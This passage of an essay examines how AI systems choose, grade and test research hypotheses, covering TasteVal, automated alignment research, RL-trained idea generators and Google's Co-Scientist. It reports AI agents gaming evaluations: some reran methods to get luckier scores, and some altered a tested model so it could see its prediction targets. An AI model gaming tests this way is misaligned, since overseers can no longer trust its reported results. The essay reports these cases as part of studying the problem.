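| Coin toss | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doctors would already prescribe the drug in case A, so testing it rarely changes their decision. In case B they would not prescribe it without a test, and there is a 10% chance that the test leads to a benefit of 100. The coin toss changes no decision, so it is worth nothing.

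For a drug trial, a funder can at least estimate these numbers. In basic science, a funder can usually estimate only the cost with any confidence. Nobody can list all the later decisions a result might affect, or say how much better they would turn out. Biologists who studied bacteria from hot springs in the 1960s could not have foreseen the benefits of PCR, a method for copying DNA that came to rely on an enzyme from one of those species. The probabilities are also uncertain, because scientists may disagree about how likely a new hypothesis is and which results it predicts.

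Defenders of information measures rightly reply that a scientist who cannot estimate benefits still has to choose an experiment. Lindley intended his measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge, not to reach decisions. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, argues that scientists usually have no clear idea of how useful their results will be. He shows that maximising expected information also maximises expected benefit if the decision is what probabilities to report and the benefit comes from their accuracy. This makes the measure consistent with decision theory, but it still gives a bit of information about a coin the same value as a bit about a kidney disease. There are also other ways to measure information, and Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that statisticians have not agreed on what makes one valid.

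Another reply is that people can select for importance by choosing which data to analyze, since surprising results in a cancer dataset are more likely to matter than surprising results in general. This helps, but the unguided breast cancer run also used important data and produced nothing that the researchers considered clinically useful.

A model's ignorance may be the easiest of these problems to reduce. Agarwal and colleagues expect models' knowledge to approach the limits of human knowledge, especially when models can search the literature, and they suggest including citations in the surprise calculation. A better-informed model would be less surprised by published findings such as the one about PIK3CA and TP53, but it would be just as uncertain about the coin.

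## Letting experiments decide, in machine learning and in biology

Citations, rubrics and surprise are all indirect measures of a hypothesis's quality. The direct method is to run the experiment. In machine learning an experiment may take half an hour on one chip, so developers can already grade models this way. In biology a test usually takes weeks to years, and a laboratory can run only a few.

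### Choosing experiments for a given problem

TasteVal, the benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, consists of eight problems in AI research. The problems are secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but the researchers published one problem that they left out of the benchmark. In it, the model being tested gets about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web pages in nine languages and must pick the best 500 million for training a small model. The score is how well the small model predicts good-quality text, averaged over the nine languages.

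The model being tested chooses the experiments, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model might first ask for an equal share of each language with no filtering, as a baseline for later attempts. After each result, it decides what to try next, until the experiments have used 40 hours on one chip or five days have passed. The final score comes from test data that the model has not seen.

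Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same rules, at least two per problem, and used the best attempt at each problem as the standard. They measured efficiency by computing time, so a model that needed 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 would be twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because a model's efficiency varies greatly between problems. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

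The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so recent models reach a good solution much sooner than older ones did. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Sherburn and Jaffe define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it tests only experiment design and interpretation. A model could therefore score highly by efficiently improving something that nobody needs. TasteVal's listed limitations include omitting "significant aspects of taste, such as picking problems worth solving".

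TasteVal also supplies a clear measure of success, which researchers often have to invent. To see how much that measure helps, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and validation data on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54 times, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the scoring method.

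### Ideas built from known parts

To find out whether the models had succeeded through new ideas, the researchers had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. It used four groups: standard recipes with adjusted settings, new combinations of published methods, published methods with a structural change, and methods with at least one invented component. It placed none in the last group, and a search through about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs found no invented components either.

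The human experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% were combinations, 20% were standard recipes and 8% had a structural change. Combining known methods may be the sensible strategy with 40 hours of computing and a score to improve. TasteVal therefore can't show whether models would have new ideas on problems that required them.

The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. If identical runs differ by 0.02, a single gain of 0.01 is no reason to keep a change. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

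### Automated researchers and ten measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents a larger part of the work in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a project in the Anthropic Fellows Program. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. All ten have public benchmarks, so a program can score a proposed remedy without an expert having to judge the idea.

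For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results from that method. After another model approved the code, the agent trained a small language model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

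The score is a geometric mean, which favors methods that make progress on all the benchmarks. Suppose a method closes 40% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third. The ordinary average is about 27%, but the geometric mean is zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, though this check could miss a drop of about ten percentage points.

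The top method for each of the ten failures also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents also had about 150 scored attempts per failure, and the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 2 points, the winner would look about 5 points better than it was. The methods' success on unseen benchmarks shows that they work, but that test compared them with the untrained models, not with the human ideas.

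A second comparison is more relevant to grading ideas in advance. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Presumably, an agent that can test an idea in half an hour loses little by starting with a poor one, so picking the best idea beforehand matters much less.

The agents explored a fairly narrow range of ideas. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach already prominent in the literature. In two further runs, an LLM judge rejected any method it rated as not novel enough. The winning methods in these runs scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more novel method did much better for power-seeking but worse for flattery.

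Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported.

### Training an idea generator on results

The agents in that project learned from earlier results by reading them. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, a Stanford study, also used results as the reward in reinforcement learning, which changed the idea generator itself. The generator, Qwen3-30B, worked both on improving a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems and on making a small language model learn faster. An automatic system turned each idea into code and ran it. The reward was the measured performance, or zero if the code failed.

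On the mathematics problem, the average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.34 over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round did not improve. For discovery, the best idea matters more than the average, since a laboratory needs only one method that works very well.

On the language-model problem, the generator increasingly proposed two simple changes. One replaced a standard component with a similar one, and the other averaged several saved versions of the model. These two changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 after 68 rounds.

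Scoring failed code as zero helps explain this. Suppose a simple idea runs 95% of the time and reaches 50% accuracy, while a complicated one runs 40% of the time and reaches 65%. Their average rewards are 0.475 and 0.26, so training favours the simple idea even though the complicated one is better. In the study, ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and the model learned to reason less. The researchers tried penalising ideas that resembled each other, but saw no clear benefit and stopped those runs early.

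The researchers got more useful results when they left the generator unchanged and put earlier ideas and their scores in its prompt. With this method, which is similar to AlphaEvolve's, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student solution from a Stanford course. On the other problem, Claude Opus 4.5 cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

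Using real experimental results did not prevent overoptimisation either. During early development, models several times changed the language model being tested so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. Useless methods then received excellent scores, and the researchers had to rewrite the test to prevent this. The experiments were also small, so an idea that did well in them may not help a larger model.

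Biologists could not copy this training method directly. The 68 rounds needed about 8,700 experiments. If a laboratory could run 128 experiments at once and each batch took three months, the same training would take 17 years.

A possible shortcut is to train a model to predict results, as Si and colleagues suggest after studying ideas that people carried out. TasteVal gives some evidence about how well this might work. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from guessing that the score wouldn't change from last time and the lowest error that random variation allows. That accuracy is useful for deciding which experiments to skip, but the models could see earlier results on the same problem, which a judge of a new biological hypothesis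 usually can't.

### A tournament of biological hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents based on the language model Gemini. A scientist gives it a goal, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a certain disease. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise and rewrite them, and a tournament ranks them. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the matches as scientific debates between agents, and reports that the system uses most of its computing to check hypotheses.

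The tournament uses Elo ratings, which were developed for chess. If hypotheses $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that $A$ wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A 200-point lead means a 76% chance of winning. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and an unexpected win earns more. If a match can transfer at most 32 points, a hypothesis rated 1,400 gains about 8 points by beating one rated 1,200, but the lower-rated one gains about 24 if it wins.

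Elo ratings in chess are based on the results of actual games. In Co-Scientist, a language model judges debates between hypotheses, so a rating measures how often the model picks that hypothesis as the winner. Ratings rise as the system uses more computing time, which shows that later hypotheses beat earlier ones in the model's judgement. But the ratings would also rise if the system were only learning to argue better.

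Google Research checked the ratings in two ways. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were more likely to be correct. This is evidence that the debates can favour truth, but GPQA has no questions about whether an untested hypothesis is worth testing. The second check came closer to that question by having experts compare Co-Scientist's output with other models' on 11 research goals. Their preferences appeared to agree with the ratings, though Google Research notes that the sample was small. The experts were also judging text, like the reviewers in the Stanford studies, whose scores barely predicted how ideas would turn out.

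### What the laboratory confirmed

Laboratory results are better evidence. Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts chose five of the 30 highest-rated proposals to test, and three of the five drugs killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

The effects depended on the type of cell. Thakur (2026) reports in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* that one proposed compound, KIRA6, was most active against one of the four leukaemia cell lines and weaker against others. The researchers also included a line of non-cancerous cells, an important precaution because a compound that is toxic to cells in general would also kill leukaemia cells.

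*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results support only the claim that the system "generated candidates that received in vitro support in expert-guided settings". "In vitro" means outside a living body. Many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish fail as treatments because they don't reach the tumour or they harm the patient.

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) included a small comparison between drugs suggested by Co-Scientist and drugs picked by a human expert. The study tested treatments for liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage, on organoids, tiny laboratory-grown models of an organ. Two of the three drugs Co-Scientist suggested reduced scarring. Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the experiments, picked two drugs himself, and neither helped, according to Google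 DeepMind (2026). Vorinostat, a cancer drug suggested by Co-Scientist, blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring.

The results for vorinostat are encouraging, but the comparison with Peltz is too small to show who chooses better. If only two of the five drugs work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three picks 30% of the time by chance alone. Experts also helped choose those three from the top-ranked suggestions, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the paper about the system published in *Nature* in May 2026.

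### Whether the hypotheses were new

The best-known test of Co-Scientist involved no new experiment. Researchers at Imperial College London had spent about ten years studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria, and wanted to know how one such piece could get into many different species. Their answer, unpublished at the time, was that it picks up tails from different viruses that infect bacteria, and the tail determines which species it can enter. Co-Scientist proposed the same explanation in two days.

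Levey, in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, reports that the team chose a question it had already answered because testing new answers could take years. This is a clever way to get a quick result. But the team's ten years included work on experiments as well as ideas, so the AI's two days should be compared only with the time the team took to think of the hypothesis. The team had also chosen the question and knew that it had an answer.

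The answer was less new than it first appeared. According to New Scientist's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, the system had access to the team's 2023 paper, which already said that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also use loose tails outside the cell. On the forum LessWrong, the commenter noggin scratcher describes Co-Scientist's contribution as interpolating from information it had been given.

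That seems a fair description, but the contribution still has some value. Specialists had taken time to find the missing step, even though they had written the 2023 paper. How impressive the contribution is depends on how many other explanations a well-informed biologist would have found plausible. Someone could measure this by giving the same paper and question to biologists who did not know the answer.

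The liver result raises a similar question about whether the system can go beyond the literature or is mainly good at searching it. Google DeepMind says that a handful of papers had already linked one of the two successful drugs to liver fibrosis. This hardly matters to a patient, since a neglected drug that works is as good as a new one.

### What happened to the rejected hypotheses

In all these experiments, the laboratory tested only hypotheses near the top of the ranking. Nobody knows how the others would have done, so it is hard to tell whether the ranking helped.

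Suppose a system proposes 100 drugs for a disease, and a laboratory tests the top five. Three of them work. The same result could occur in very different situations:

| | Top five that work | Other 95 that would work | What the ranking did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 3 (60%) | 57 (60%) | Nothing, since a random choice would have done as well |
| Situation B | 3 (60%) | 5 (5%) | Made success about 11 times as likely |
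| Situation C | 3 (60%) | 76 (80%) | Made success less likely |

The tournament wastes computing in situation A, where the system is good at proposing drugs but can't rank them, but it is extremely valuable in situation B. Even in situation B, the laboratory has missed five drugs that work, and one of them may be the best treatment.

Testing a few rejected drugs, chosen at random, would help tell these situations apart. In situation A, the chance that ten such drugs all fail is about one in 10,000. Ten failures would be much better evidence for the ranking than another success from the top of the list, though they would not show that the ranking is perfect. Even if about a quarter of the rejected drugs worked, all ten tests would still fail about 5% of the time.

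In the leukaemia study, experts chose five of the 30 top-ranked proposals to test, so the three successes may reflect their judgement as much as the tournament ranking. A laboratory could separate the two effects by also testing some of the 25 proposals that the experts passed over.

Cost is the usual reason for not running such tests. A laboratory that can test only five drugs will be reluctant to use one of those tests on a drug it expects to fail. Cost is less of a problem in machine learning. In Kanke's study of AI-proposed experiments, agents attempted all 415, regardless of rank. AlphaEvolve likewise scores every program it writes.

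The missing results would also affect a model trained to predict laboratory outcomes. If its training data included only top-ranked hypotheses, it would learn to choose among proposals that the tournament already ranks highly. It could not learn that the tournament consistently rejects a promising kind of drug.

### Failed experiments and neglected ideas

A failed test does not always mean that the hypothesis was wrong. The experiment may have been faulty, or not sensitive enough. Suppose a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true. The test detects a real effect 60% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the hypothesis is true is

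$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.95} \approx 15\%$$

A second independent failure would lower the probability to about 7%. A grader that gave the hypothesis zero after the first failure would ignore a real chance of success. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative, and argues that AI systems will need to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results.

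A hypothesis can also be useful because it fails. One example comes from the history of mRNA vaccines. Cells use mRNA as instructions for making proteins. In the 1990s the biochemist Katalin Karikó hoped to use synthetic mRNA in heart surgery. Surgeons often bypass a blocked artery with a vein from the patient's leg, but the transplanted vein can clot. Karikó wanted to give the vein's cells mRNA for a protein that holds a clot-dissolving enzyme in place.

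Synthetic mRNA caused strong inflammation, as if it were an invading virus. The idea was a failure when scored as a treatment. But Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman noticed that tRNA, another kind of RNA, caused much less inflammation and contained chemically modified building blocks. They proposed that putting a modified building block into mRNA would reduce the immune response, and their experiments showed that it did.

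*Nature* rejected their paper, and for years few companies saw its medical importance. The discovery was later used in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines against COVID-19. Expert reviewers had given a low grade to a result that already had experimental support.

This history suggests two arguments. The stronger is that a score based only on whether an experiment succeeds will miss what people learn from failure. This seems right, and a measure of information would do better, because the inflammation was surprising and led to a better question. The weaker argument is that neglected hypotheses deserve more attention because some turn out to be important. We remember Karikó and Weissman because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the neglected hypotheses that deserved their neglect. A funder therefore can't use this history to decide what share of its money to spend on unpopular ideas.

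### More hypotheses than tests

If AI speeds up writing hypotheses more than testing them, laboratories will build up a longer backlog of untested ones. Suppose a laboratory can test four hypotheses a year, and AI raises the number of plausible proposals from six a year to 40. The backlog now grows by 36 a year instead of two, but the laboratory can also be much choosier. It benefits from the extra choice only if it can tell which four to test. If it grades the proposals poorly, it mainly has more of them to read.

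### Making biological tests cheaper

The alternative to grading hypotheses better is to test more of them. In automated laboratories, robots handle samples and run measurements, and software may also choose the next experiment. An early example is Coscientist, a chemistry system by Boiko and colleagues that is unrelated to Google's similarly named AI co-scientist.

Robots increase the number of tests that can be run more than they speed up each one. Suppose a technician needs four days to prepare an experiment and the cells need ten days to respond. A robot that cuts the preparation to half a day shortens the experiment only from 14 days to 10.5, but it may be able to prepare 100 samples at once.

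Running tests in sequence is better than running them in parallel, because scientists can use each result to plan the next test. Sherburn and Jaffe similarly argue that, in computing, a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round. A laboratory that tests 100 compounds in one batch finishes sooner than one that tests ten batches of ten, but the second laboratory can revise its plan up to nine times.

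Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, shows how experimental results can guide what researchers test next. Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?* describes Robin and Co-Scientist as research assistants, and people still carried out Robin's laboratory work. The goal was to treat dry macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Thakur describes how Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. After the first experiments, it recommended measuring which genes were active in cells treated with one compound. This showed increased activity in a gene involved in moving fats out of cells. Robin then suggested two more drugs, and one of them, ripasudil, had the same effect. These results don't show that the treatment would work in patients.

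With enough automation, researchers could run a version of TasteVal in biology. They could give several models the same goal, such as making a certain protein more stable, along with the same robots and the same number of tests, and score each model by the number of rounds it needed. Like TasteVal, this would measure skill at experiments but not the ability to choose a worthwhile goal. The laboratory would need strict controls to stop a model from ordering something dangerous, such as a toxin.

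Another disadvantage of fast tests is that they usually measure a proxy. A drug can reduce scarring in an organoid and fail in a person, because an organoid reproduces only some features of a liver. If a system ran thousands of organoid tests and learned from the results, it might find drugs that work in organoids but not in people, just as the Stanford models found a way to access the words they were meant to predict. Testing some of the most promising drugs in animals would catch some of these failures, but animal tests are slow.

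Automation could also narrow the range of hypotheses. A robot that handles cells in plastic dishes can test whether a drug kills them, but not whether a change in diet prevents a disease over 20 years. If developers train a model on whatever the robot can measure, it will learn to propose hypotheses the robot can test. Similarly, the Stanford generator converged on two changes that were easy to code.
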